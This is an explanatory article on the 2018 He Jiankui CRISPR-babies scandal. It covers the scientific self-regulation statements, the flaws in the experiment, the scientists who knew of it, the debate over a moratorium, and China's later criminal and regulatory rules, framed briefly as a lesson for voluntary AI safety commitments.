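# The He Jiankui gene-edited babies affair and what it implies for AI self-governance

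## The agreement against editing embryos, and He Jiankui's experiment

The He Jiankui affair is a scandal in medical research that began in November 2018, when the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui (He is the family name) announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. They were the first known gene-edited children. Three years earlier, leading scientists from several countries, including China, had agreed that it would be irresponsible to attempt such a birth yet. A Chinese court later sent He to prison. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the case because much of AI companies' safety work also depends on voluntary promises. Some of these writers cite the affair as proof that voluntary restraint fails, while others stress how few people have followed He's example.

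He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool derived from a defence system in bacteria. It combines Cas9, an enzyme that cuts both strands of DNA, with a short piece of RNA that guides the enzyme to a matching stretch of the genome. The cell then repairs the cut, usually by rejoining the ends imperfectly. This adds or removes a few DNA letters, which is often enough to disable a gene. Inserting a chosen sequence is harder because the cell has to copy it from a template. Edits to a patient's somatic cells, such as blood cells, stay with the patient. But if someone edits sperm, eggs or an embryo to make a child, the change can also reach the child's reproductive cells and be inherited by later generations. Biologists call this heritable genome editing, or germline editing.

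### The 1975 model and the 2015 statement

Biologists had a precedent for restraining themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous. Researchers largely kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk, and that the most hazardous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on their advice. The feared accidents did not happen, and the field flourished. Asilomar became the standard example of scientific self-regulation, in which researchers notice a danger in their own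 work and set limits before a legislature does.

Forty years later, scientists tried the same approach with embryo editing. The Stanford law professor Greely (2019) recounts in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* that in March 2015 a group of scientists writing in *Science* urged colleagues to "strongly discourage" any attempt to create a germline-edited child while the wider discussion went on. That December, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its twelve organisers included Berg and the virologist David Baltimore, who had both helped organise Asilomar, along with Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, and two Chinese researchers.

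The organisers' closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), set two conditions for any clinical use of germline editing. Researchers must have resolved the relevant safety and efficacy questions, weighing risks against benefits and alternatives, and there must be "broad societal consensus" that the proposed application is appropriate. The work should also go ahead only under regulatory oversight. A footnote defined clinical use to include research as well as therapy, so the conditions also covered pregnancies started as experiments. Scientists could edit early embryos in the laboratory but should not start a pregnancy with them. The organisers judged that no proposed use yet met the conditions, and they asked for the question to be revisited regularly as knowledge and public views changed.

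The statement was not binding. Its signatories acknowledged that each nation has the authority to regulate activity within its borders, and did not explain how anyone would know when a societal consensus had been reached.

### The 2017 criteria and the dispute over them

In February 2017 a committee of the US academies went into more detail. In the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), its members concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted", though only after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. They listed ten things that a regulatory framework would have to contain:

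- no reasonable alternative;
- use only to prevent a serious disease or condition;
- editing only of genes that convincing evidence shows to cause the disease or strongly predispose to it;
- conversion of those genes only to versions already prevalent in the population and associated with ordinary health, with little or no evidence of harm;
- credible data on risks and likely benefits;
- rigorous oversight of participants' health and safety during the trial;
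- plans for follow-up over several generations that still respect personal autonomy;
- maximum transparency consistent with patients' privacy;
- continued reassessment of benefits and risks, with broad public participation;
- reliable safeguards against extension to other uses.

The committee conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease or condition" were "necessarily vague", and expected societies to interpret them differently. It thought some opponents of heritable editing might find the list so strict that no trial could ever pass.

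He Jiankui thought he had met the 2017 committee's criteria. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for *Science*, describes a dinner two days before his talk in Hong Kong, at which the bioethicist Alta Charo, a member of the committee, asked him whether he understood the importance of these principles. He answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

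The claim is easier to defend for some items on the list than for others. HIV infection is a serious disease by any definition. He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. In his Hong Kong talk, *Human embryo editing*, he said that a natural variant that disables the gene exists in as much as a tenth of the population in several European countries. He had data from mice, monkeys and human embryos, a plan to monitor the children for 18 years, and a hospital ethics approval, which investigators later found to be forged. One can even argue that there is no alternative if the goal is lifelong resistance to HIV, since there is no vaccine. But he kept the trial secret, so it did not offer maximum transparency, and no regulator oversaw it. The ordinary form of CCR5 is also a healthy gene, which causes disease only in the remote sense that a virus can exploit it.

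Critics still put some of the blame on the committee. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University, told Cohen that scientific leaders had failed to draw a bright enough red line and had "contributed to this". The change in wording gives his complaint some support. The organisers of the 2015 summit had asked for societal consensus, whereas the 2017 list includes public participation, which a researcher can have without winning anyone's agreement. Richard Hynes, who also helped write the report, replied that reading it as permission for He strained the facts. Charo doubted that He would have held back if the committee had called for a moratorium instead.

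The report can hardly have given He the idea for his experiment, though its wording gave him something to cite afterwards. Investigators in Guangdong province traced his project team to June 2016, eight months before the report came out, according to findings that *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) quotes from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He also knew the argument for waiting. A few weeks before the report was published, he told other researchers at a small meeting in California that making gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks after that meeting, on 7 March 2017, he applied for ethics approval to do so.

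### Eight couples, three children

He, then 33 and an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, found his volunteers through Baihualin, a Beijing AIDS support group. In every couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not. Two couples came to the first consent meeting, on 10 June 2017. Eight couples eventually joined, and one later dropped out. The team paid the medical costs. The consent form presented the work as AIDS vaccine research, and Chen and colleagues fault He for not telling participants that there were already safe ways to avoid infecting a child. He maintained that the couples were well educated and that he had taken them through the form line by line.

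The couples may have had another reason to agree. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the trial offered them fertility treatment that an ordinary clinic would have refused them.

The team added gene editing to the usual in vitro fertilisation procedure. They washed the sperm to remove any virus, then injected each egg with a sperm, the Cas9 protein and its guide RNA, according to Science News' *The researcher who created CRISPR twins defends his work*. After several days, when an embryo had become a blastocyst, a ball of cells almost ready to implant, they removed three to five cells and sequenced their DNA.

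He told questioners in Hong Kong that 31 embryos had been injected and 70 per cent of them, or about 22, successfully edited, according to *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies* (Greely, 2021). The result is less impressive in light of his slides, which show that 12 of the 19 blastocysts he sequenced still contained unedited copies of CCR5, as two gene-editing researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences point out in their critique, *Gene-edited babies* (Wang and Yang, 2019).

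A first attempt to transfer an edited embryo had failed by January 2018. In a later attempt, the team transferred two embryos to a woman in late March or early April, according to another extract from Greely's book that Stanford Law School published. In October 2018 she gave birth by emergency caesarean to non-identical twins, whom He called Lulu and Nana. A second woman was in early pregnancy by the time of the Hong Kong summit. Her child was born in 2019, and the court that convicted He that December counted three gene-edited babies.

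### What the edits did

CCR5-Δ32, the natural variant that protects against HIV, lacks a particular run of 32 DNA letters. People who inherit it from both parents resist most HIV infection, though some strains can still infect them. People with one copy tend to fall ill more slowly once infected. In the summary of an unpublished manuscript, He wrote that his team had reproduced this variant, but they had not. MIT Technology Review showed the manuscript to four experts for *China's CRISPR babies* (2019), and one of them, the genome-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov, called the claim "a deliberate falsehood".

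Both of Nana's copies of CCR5 are altered, while Lulu has one intact copy and one that lacks 15 letters. Three letters code for one building block of a protein, so Lulu's edited copy probably still yields a protein only five blocks short. Her other copy works normally, so she has partial resistance to HIV at best. Nana's edits should disable the gene, but He's team never tested whether they keep HIV out. Wang and Yang saw no sign that He had tried to introduce the natural variant, because every experiment he showed relied on the cell's imprecise repair.

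Urnov described a test the team did not run. They could have frozen the embryos, made the same edits in immune cells in a dish, and exposed those cells to HIV to see which survived. This was a known procedure and would have put no child at risk.

Disabling CCR5 may also do harm. The protein contributes to normal immune defence, and mice without it are more vulnerable to several viruses. Carriers of the natural variant are generally healthy, but that evidence comes mainly from people of European descent. Wang and Yang note that nobody has found a person with two copies of the variant in Chinese populations, which makes the effects in a Chinese child hard to predict.

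Mosaicism arises when Cas9 keeps cutting after the embryo has begun to divide, so that different cells end up with different edits or none. Experts interpreted He's data differently. Wang and Yang thought the sequencing of cord blood, umbilical cord and placenta suggested only two versions of the gene in each girl, but they found this result surprisingly clean and could not verify it. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw overlapping signals in the sequencing readouts and concluded that the embryos were clearly mosaic. If Musunuru is right, even Nana may have many cells that HIV can enter. He Jiankui knew about the problem from his animal work, but the manuscript does not discuss what his team found when they looked for it in the twins.

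Cuts in the wrong place, or off-target edits, are even harder to rule out. He reported one possible off-target edit, far from any known gene, in an embryo that he later transferred, and he told the parents about it. His team could not find the edit again after the birth. But the few cells they had tested before the transfer never became part of either girl, and the test would have missed an off-target edit in the cells that stayed in the embryo. Urnov objects that no one in the field can show that an embryo has no off-target edits without taking apart every cell, which would destroy the embryo.

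### The weak medical case

Sperm washing, not the editing, protected the twins from their father's infection. Rita Vassena, a scientist at a fertility clinic, told MIT Technology Review that clinics had used the technique for almost two decades in thousands of patients. Drugs had also already reduced the father's virus to undetectable levels. The remaining risk was that the girls might catch HIV later in life, which most people avoid by taking ordinary precautions.

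The chemist David Liu put this to He in Hong Kong and asked what unmet need these particular patients had. He answered that millions of children needed protection, that there was no vaccine, and that he had seen a village where 30 per cent of the people were infected. He also wanted to spare the couples' children the stigma their fathers had suffered. These are reasons to work on HIV, but they do not show that two healthy embryos needed an untested change to their genes. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) likewise listed "an inadequate medical indication" among the experiment's flaws.

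### What outsiders have confirmed

Chinese investigators confirmed the outline of the story, and the court confirmed the number of children. Almost everything known about the edits comes from He's slides and manuscript. At least two leading journals, *Nature* and *JAMA*, considered the work, but it was still unpublished a year after the announcement. Greely, one of the four experts who read the manuscript, believed that the babies were probably real and probably edited, but saw "no, or almost no, independent evidence" for anything in it. He Jiankui also gave a false birth date, in November, perhaps to make the family harder to trace.

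The children's health is equally hard to judge. In Hong Kong, He described the twins as normal and healthy at birth. When Cohen published his investigation in August 2019, no information about the twins' health or the third baby's fate was public. Since his release from prison in 2022, He has told interviewers that all three are well. Both accounts come from He himself, and good health in childhood would in any case reveal little about illnesses that appear in adulthood.

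### The announcement

He and Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist he had hired, planned to go public a month or two after the Hong Kong summit, with a journal paper and an exclusive Associated Press story appearing together. But on 8 November, after the twins' birth, He had entered the trial in China's public registry without telling Ferrell. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published his story on the evening of 25 November, US time (Monday morning in Hong Kong). The Associated Press soon published Marchione's story on the twins' birth, and He released five YouTube videos defending the work.

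Doudna, who was helping to organise the summit, had known about the babies for three days, since He sent her an email with the subject line "Babies Born". At first she thought it was a joke. When she met He in a hotel lobby that Monday, he asked her whether he should mention the babies in his talk. The slides he had sent in advance did not mention implanted embryos.

He Jiankui spoke on 28 November. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge write in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that about 400 people attended, along with nearly 100 reporters and photographers, and that more than a million people watched online. He presented for 20 minutes and then took questions, and his answer to one revealed the second pregnancy. Baltimore, who chaired the organising committee, reminded the audience of the 2015 conditions and called the experiment irresponsible. "There has been a failure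 of self-regulation by the scientific community," he added, and blamed a lack of transparency. An audience member asked He why he had crossed a line he must have known about, and why he had done so in secret. He replied that he had presented his research at scientific meetings in the United States and Asia, and had consulted American experts before and during the trial.

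## Who knew, and why nobody stopped it

Baltimore had blamed the failure of self-regulation on a lack of transparency when he spoke on stage in Hong Kong. Soon afterwards, he gave another reason in an interview for Cohen's *After last week’s shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies* (2018): "we had no authority to stop him". He added that the Asilomar agreement had no international authority behind it either, yet as far as he knew everyone had kept to it.

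Baltimore's two reasons apply to different people. China's National Health Commission and He Jiankui's university had authority over him, but both said they had known nothing about the experiment. Several scientists abroad knew about it but had no authority over him, and none of them told anyone who did.

### Rules without penalties

What He did had been against the rules in China since 2003, when the health and science ministries issued ethical principles for stem cell research that ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo. In *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, Zou, Li and Tao (2025) explain that breaking this rule carried no specific charge or sentence, and that for many such rules the only sanction was a warning or a notice of criticism. The court that later imprisoned He convicted him of practising medicine illegally. In *Human genome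 editing: how to prevent rogue actors*, Townsend (2020) writes that the editing itself broke no civil or criminal statute, and suspects that a team with medical licences might have been free to do the same.

The main safeguard was review by a hospital ethics committee. He Jiankui applied to HarMoniCare, a high-end women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen. His application cited the 2017 American report as an endorsement but left out its warnings. Seven committee members appeared to have signed it, including the chair, a hospital administrator and former director of He's gene-sequencing company, Direct Genomics. After the scandal broke, the hospital said the committee had never met to discuss the trial and that it suspected forgery. Guangdong investigators also concluded that He had forged the papers, and he pleaded guilty to this, according to The Rice Thresher, the student newspaper at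 his former university, in *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020).

Ryan Ferrell, He's publicist, gave Goodyear (2023) a different account in *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing*. He said that doctors collected the eggs and transferred the embryos at another hospital, in Guangzhou, which had not approved the trial. According to Ferrell, the Guangzhou administrators found out only after the twins' birth, then hurriedly signed and backdated a form accepting HarMoniCare's approval. Ferrell had worked for He and later for He's wife, so he had some reason to spread the blame. Even if he is right that the HarMoniCare approval was genuine, nobody at the hospital doing the work had reviewed the trial beforehand. The team also got around the ban on fertility treatment for people with HIV by sending healthy people to take the blood tests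 in the couples' place.

In *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* (The Hastings Center, 2023), Joy Zhang and Ruipeng Lei identify three weaknesses that He exploited. The government had encouraged academics to work with industry without building the ethical oversight to match. Supervision was so fragmented that institutions often knew little about what the others were doing. Hospitals and universities also varied widely in how well they understood research ethics.

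Zhang and Lei compare He Jiankui's consent form to a business contract written to protect the researchers. Goodyear found that participants had to keep the team's commercial secrets and that only He could publicise the experiment, including by putting the babies' pictures on billboards. The researchers accepted no responsibility for unexpected mutations. In return, each couple was to receive medical services and stipends worth about $40,000. The form mentioned off-target edits, but Chen and colleagues fault it for not explaining what such edits could mean for a child.

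He did not tell the couples that he had a financial interest in the field. Chen and colleagues report that he owned six companies and held significant stakes in seven, two of them in genetic testing. This private backing probably made him less dependent than most academics on grant agencies, which might have asked questions. He also had plenty of public support. Direct Genomics started with a reported $6 million from a Shenzhen scheme for attracting researchers, and The Scientist reported that the government may have funded the trial itself.

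It is unclear how much officials knew. Ferrell told Goodyear that a senior Communist Party official had offered support as long as the work was not too controversial. Ferrell also said that Xie Bingwen, a deputy district head in Shenzhen, had influenced the choice of CCR5. Xie did not respond when Cohen tried to reach him. The Harvard geneticist George Church thinks a state with China's surveillance must have known all along, particularly because He was not very secretive. Church's view is a guess, but no independent inquiry has tested the official denials either.

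The public trial registry was no obstacle. Zhang and Lei note that no authority reviewed He's belated entry.

### The scientists He told

Ferrell listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing before it became public. Michael Deem, a bioengineer at Rice University in Texas who had supervised He's doctorate, seems to have been the most involved. A video of the first consent meeting, in June 2017, shows him sitting across the table from the couples. Deem defended the experiment in AP's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) and said he was present when some participants gave consent. Deem also held "a small stake" in two of He's companies.

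Deem's lawyers later said he had not met the twins' parents or anyone else whose embryos the team edited. But STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In ‘CRISPR Babies’ Project* (2019) reported that the paper He's team submitted to *Nature* listed Deem as senior author. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* notes that a source told STAT in 2022 that Deem had regularly received data from the trial, which Deem denies. Rice opened an investigation in November 2018, but more than a year later The Rice Thresher could find no public update. Deem left the university in the summer of 2020.

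Stephen Quake, a Stanford bioengineer, had supervised He as a postdoctoral researcher and had known of his ambition for several years. Quake says he discouraged it and, when that failed, urged He to obtain ethical approval and publish in a peer-reviewed journal. When He emailed in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, Quake replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" In private notes that Goodyear obtained, He wrote that Quake had helped more actively, including by suggesting that He tell a hospital director that approving the work would make the hospital famous. Quake denies coaching him.

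The pediatrician Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, had helped write the 2017 report. Early in 2018, He Jiankui told Porteus that a hospital ethics board had approved the trial. Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining why the trial was wrong and told him to consult senior Chinese colleagues. Porteus heard nothing more and assumed that He Jiankui had given up. The first embryo transfer had already failed, but the one that led to the twins was one to three months away. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus told AP.

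A third Stanford academic, the physician and bioethicist William Hurlbut, spent many hours with He from early 2017, trying to slow him down. They met five days before the first consent meeting, but He did not mention that the study had begun. Hurlbut told AP that by about the end of October 2018 he suspected that He Jiankui had implanted an edited embryo. Hurlbut admonished him again, but the twins had already been born.

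Stanford investigated after the president of He's university accused Quake of giving instructions for the experiment, according to The New York Times' *Stanford clears professor of helping with gene-edited babies experiment* (2019). A faculty member and an outside investigator cleared all three men. They found that the researchers had taken no part in the work, had no financial ties to it and had expressed serious concerns, according to Stanford's *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* (2019). He Jiankui had also told them that he had ethics approval. Stanford released no details of the evidence, and its statement does not address whether any of the three should have alerted someone.

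Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, advised Direct Genomics. When He emailed him in April 2018 about the pregnancy, Mello answered that he was glad for him but would "rather not be kept in the loop". Mello warned that He was risking the child's health without a real medical need, and that the treatment would add to the stigma around HIV. Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to the company, as Choi and Marchione (2019) report in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*. Mark DeWitt, a biophysicist at Berkeley, saw a draft of the paper about the twins, in which He thanked him for editing it. DeWitt disputes having edited it, and told AP that his comments were "pretty general" and that he had tried to dissuade He.

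Some prominent Chinese scientists also knew, or were close enough to find out. Yu Jun, a genome scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat beside Deem at the consent meeting but says he paid no attention to the proceedings. Pei Duanqing, who headed one of the academy's institutes in Guangzhou and helped organise the Hong Kong summit, learned of the implanted embryos a few months beforehand, according to two of Cohen's unnamed sources. Pei strongly criticised the work, and Goodyear writes that he warned He Jiankui that he would go to jail.

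### Why they kept quiet

Kofler (2019) observes in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that scientists who have discussed their silence often say they were unsure of He's intentions. He Jiankui encouraged that uncertainty. In July 2017, with the trial under way, he told a conference in New York that the field should move slowly because a single failure might kill it. Uncertainty is a reasonable defence for William Hurlbut, at least until the autumn of 2018, but not for Quake and Mello, who knew about the pregnancy in April of that year.

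Confidentiality also discouraged disclosure. Researchers share unpublished ideas on the understanding that colleagues will not pass them on, and Greely points out that an informant risks losing collaborators or being sued. Chen and colleagues accept that these risks are real, but reply that serious wrongdoing can outweigh the presumption of confidentiality, and that professional codes ask scientists to report misconduct even when doing so harms their own interests. No law obliged the foreign scientists to speak, but Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, told AP that they had an ethical responsibility to do so.

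Even someone willing to report the experiment had no obvious place to do so. Porteus has said that he thought about telling someone but did not know whom. Greely notes that a Stanford professor can take concerns about a colleague to a dean, but would hardly know whom to contact at a university in Shenzhen. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) argues for a body to receive such reports. Such a body might have helped Porteus, but the lack of one explains less in Pei's case. If Cohen's sources are right, Pei knew about the experiment while working in the same province, and he did not need an international body to reach the Chinese authorities.

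Chen and colleagues think that reporting the trial could have prevented the births, and the speed with which publicity ended the experiment supports them. Four days after the journalist Antonio Regalado exposed the trial, the Chinese government ordered He's team to stop work. If Porteus had gone public early in 2018, the twins might never have been born. By April it was too late to prevent their birth, but Quake or Mello could still have prevented the third child's. Ferrell says that when he learned of the first pregnancy, he told He to stop implanting embryos, but the team carried on.

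### Was He a rogue?

Greely calls He a rogue scientist because he secretly did something that he knew, or should have known, others would condemn, and allegedly committed fraud to do it. The Guangdong investigators likewise blamed his pursuit of "personal fame", as Normile (2019) reports in *Scientist behind CRISPR twins sharply criticized in government probe, loses job*. There is good evidence for this view, since he deceived colleagues about the trial's progress and ignored people he had asked for advice. But he could not have done it alone, and Church told Cohen that he "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". The court convicted two embryologists along with him, and an unusual number of people knew his plans.

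J. Benjamin Hurlbut, William Hurlbut's son and the historian who criticised the 2017 report, thinks the label suits scientific leaders because it spares them from examining their own part. Hurlbut told Goodyear that He Jiankui had become "a kind of scapegoat". But the younger Hurlbut is not a detached observer, since Greely also names him among those who had talked to He about embryo editing and told nobody beforehand.

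Others blame a research culture that rewards being first. J. Benjamin Hurlbut says in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Jiankui He: A Sorry Tale of High-Stakes Science* that He was "acting in line with" a culture that prizes provocative research and celebrity. Chen and colleagues point to the national ambition to overtake Western science. State television had celebrated He's sequencing machine in 2017, and the *People's Daily* website hailed the twins as a historic breakthrough before deleting the story. He had absorbed similar values in California, where he admired Quake for combining science with business. He also compared himself to Robert Edwards, the IVF pioneer who faced condemnation in 1978 and won a Nobel Prize in 2010.

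All this helps to explain why He expected applause, and it may also help to explain his secrecy. Many Chinese scientists prefer to surprise the world with a finished result, according to Renzong Qiu, Ruipeng Lei and Xiaomei Zhai in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (2019), and colleagues might have been wary if He had published his animal experiments. But culture cannot be the whole explanation. Other Chinese teams worked under the same pressures and had been editing human embryos since 2015, yet none is known to have started a pregnancy. The first of those teams used embryos that could not develop into a child.

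A more radical criticism is that scientists should not have been setting the limits by themselves. In *Are scientists’ reactions to ‘CRISPR babies’ about ethics or self-governance?*, Frahm and Doezema (2019) ask who decides the "international ethical norms" that Collins accused He of flouting. J. Benjamin Hurlbut objected in *Nature* that scientific leaders were drafting standards for edited babies before anyone had settled whether making them could be acceptable, a question he argues belongs to humanity as a whole.

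This argument is strong about who has the right to decide, but less convincing about what would have stopped He. The 2015 statement had already asked for a broad societal consensus, and he went ahead without one. The public might not have been stricter, either. In a 2019 Chinese survey that Chen and colleagues cite, more than 60 per cent supported therapeutic genome editing in adults and children, though editing embryos is a different matter. The criticism applies better to how scientists handled what they knew. Most of those who objected treated the experiment as a colleague's bad idea and tried to talk him out of it in private, so the public had no chance to object until a reporter found the registry entry.

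## Calls for a moratorium and new laws in China, 2019 to 2026

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's experiment in a closing statement, published by the National Academies, but also asked for a route to future trials. They wrote that any clinical use of germline editing remained "irresponsible at this time", but they thought that progress since 2015 made it time to define a "translational pathway", the steps and standards by which the technique could reach patients. They wanted standards for laboratory evidence and for the accuracy of edits, a way to assess the competence of anyone running a trial, and enforceable rules of professional conduct. They also faulted He for a lack of transparency, though one of the fourteen signatories, Matthew Porteus, had known about the trial since early 2018.

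### The proposal for a five-year halt

Other scientists went further in March 2019, when *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) called for a global halt to all clinical uses of germline editing. Eric Lander ran the Broad Institute, a large genetics centre in Massachusetts. His 17 co-signatories included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and David Liu, who had questioned He in Hong Kong about medical need. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, also signed, but Jennifer Doudna did not.

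The group argued that everyone should have read the 2015 statement as a worldwide halt, but that it had proved inadequate. He Jiankui had gone ahead anyway, and scientists who apparently knew about his work had not done enough to stop him. Some commentators had also read later statements as weakening the demand for societal consensus.

Under the proposal, governments would publicly declare that they would permit no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself. A government that wanted to allow a particular use would first give public notice, perhaps two years ahead, and discuss the plan internationally. It would then have to show through a transparent evaluation that the use was justified, and establish that its own society broadly agreed. The group said such a consensus meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and left national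 authorities to judge whether it existed. Unlike the 2015 statement, the proposal specified who would make that judgment, but it did not specify how.

The signatories also wanted clinics, hospitals, medical schools and individual researchers to pledge not to use germline editing clinically without advance notice, full transparency and national approval, and to report any unsanctioned attempt they learned of. If such a pledge had existed in 2018, Quake and Mello would have had a clear duty to report the pregnancy. The moratorium would not cover somatic editing or laboratory work on embryos that are not transferred to a uterus.

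Lander and colleagues preferred a voluntary pledge to a treaty. An attempt at UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, to outlaw human cloning had failed, partly because states could not agree on how to treat cloning for medical research. They thought a pledge would still press governments to police their own territory, and would expose any that refused to sign or broke it. They suggested a coordinating body, possibly under the World Health Organization (WHO), and an expert panel that would report about every two years.

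### The case against a moratorium

BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that Francis Collins of the National Institutes of Health strongly backed the proposal, but other scientists did not. Hardly anyone in the dispute wanted pregnancies with gene-edited embryos immediately. Lander told NPR that since everyone agreed on waiting, calling it a moratorium "brings an important clarity", according to BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing*.

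Some critics thought the moratorium could not be enforced. A commentary in BioCentury, a biotechnology trade publication, called it "virtually impossible" to control who used such an accessible technique. It proposed that universities, governments and industry fund laboratories to determine what "safe" would mean for germline editing. The whole procedure is less accessible than the editing tool, however, because He Jiankui also needed embryologists, a working fertility clinic and willing couples, all of which a state can supervise.

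Kerry Lynn Macintosh, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objected to the halt itself in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium*. She feared that countries would turn a pause into an indefinite ban, and that the pause would deter the basic research needed to make editing safe. She also thought it might encourage laws that stigmatise edited children, who in her view were "destined to be born with genomic modifications in any event" (quoted from an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project). She wanted governments to regulate heritable editing only for safety and efficacy, and to treat enhancement the same as therapy. In a later article, which BioEdge summarised, she also rejected waiting for a broad social consensus.

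Lander and colleagues had already answered part of this. They exempted laboratory research and accepted that some countries might never lift the halt. They also thought the halt would affect few patients. Most couples who know they carry a serious genetic disease can already screen their embryos or use a donor. Only a tiny number, such as couples in which both partners have two copies of the same recessive mutation, would need editing to have a healthy, genetically related child.

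The main disagreement is about who should decide. Macintosh would leave it to regulators. Lander and colleagues replied that regulators' narrow mandate lets them weigh whether a treatment is safe and works, but not whether it is wise to use it. That is a good reason to involve more people, but not to require a societal consensus that may never be reached. Macintosh's practical predictions have been partly right. China did turn restraint into a criminal ban, but laboratory research has continued, and the further edited children she expected have not appeared.

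### Later international statements

In June 2019 the Russian molecular biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant embryos with CCR5 disabled, this time in women with HIV who responded poorly to drugs. He later turned to a mutation that causes inherited deafness, for couples whose children would otherwise all be deaf. These couples were similar to the rare ones Lander and colleagues had described, although many people would not call deafness a severe disease. Rebrikov said he would wait for official approval, and the Russian health ministry called such work premature. No pregnancy is publicly known.

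In September 2020 an international commission of the US academies and the Royal Society set out the translational pathway that the Hong Kong organisers had requested. It ruled out pregnancies from edited embryos until researchers could edit embryos reliably, and limited the first uses to serious single-gene diseases in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child. The WHO's 2021 governance framework recommended a way to report suspected illegal or unsafe experiments, which Porteus had lacked, but governments are free to ignore the framework.

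The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), issued in London in March 2023, praised somatic editing for curing once incurable diseases. The organisers still found heritable editing unacceptable for the time being, partly because nobody had established its safety and efficacy, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Medical advances and ethical dilemmas in human genome editing*. Governments never adopted the five-year pledge as a group. If they had done so in March 2019, it would have expired in March 2024.

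### The trial and the new Chinese rules

China relied on law instead. On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and all three pleaded guilty, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years in prison, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court fined them 1 million and 500,000 yuan respectively, according to AsiaNews' *Convicted gene editor He Jiankui sentenced to three years*. Prosecutors argued that none of the three was qualified to work as a doctor and that they had knowingly broken state rules and ethical principles. The court found that they had acted for "personal fame and gain" and disrupted medical order. The authorities also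 barred them for life from assisted-reproduction work.

Lawmakers and ministries then closed, in stages, the loophole that licensed doctors might have used:

- The National People's Congress adopted the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) in May 2020.
- Its standing committee passed the *Criminal Law Amendment XI* (2020) that December.
- In February 2023 the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued the *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research Involving Humans* (2023).
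- Wider rules followed that autumn in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023).
- In July 2024 the same ministry published the *Ethical Guidelines for Human Genome Editing Research*, which a national ethics committee had drafted.
- The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which covers biomedical techniques not yet in clinical use in China, took effect on 1 May 2026.

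| Rule and start date | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Code, article 1009 (January 2021) | Medical or research work on human genes or embryos that breaks state rules, endangers health, violates ethics or harms the public interest | Anyone doing such work | None of its own; injured people can sue |
| Criminal Law, article 336-1 (March 2021) | Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person | Anyone | Up to three years in prison and a fine in serious cases; three to seven years and a fine in especially serious ones |
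| Measures on research involving humans (February 2023) | Research on people, or on their samples or data, without ethics review | Hospitals, universities, research institutes and similar bodies | Discipline and administrative penalties under other laws |
| Trial ethics measures (December 2023) | Ethically sensitive research without committee review | The same bodies, and companies | Mainly penalties under other laws |
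| Genome editing guidelines (July 2024) | All clinical research on germline editing for now, and any pregnancy from edited eggs, sperm or embryos | Researchers and their institutions | None |
| State Council regulation (May 2026) | Clinical research that state rules prohibit or that raises major ethical problems | Any organisation or individual | A fine of 1 to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million; a five-year research ban. Responsible individuals face smaller fines and a ban of ten years to life |

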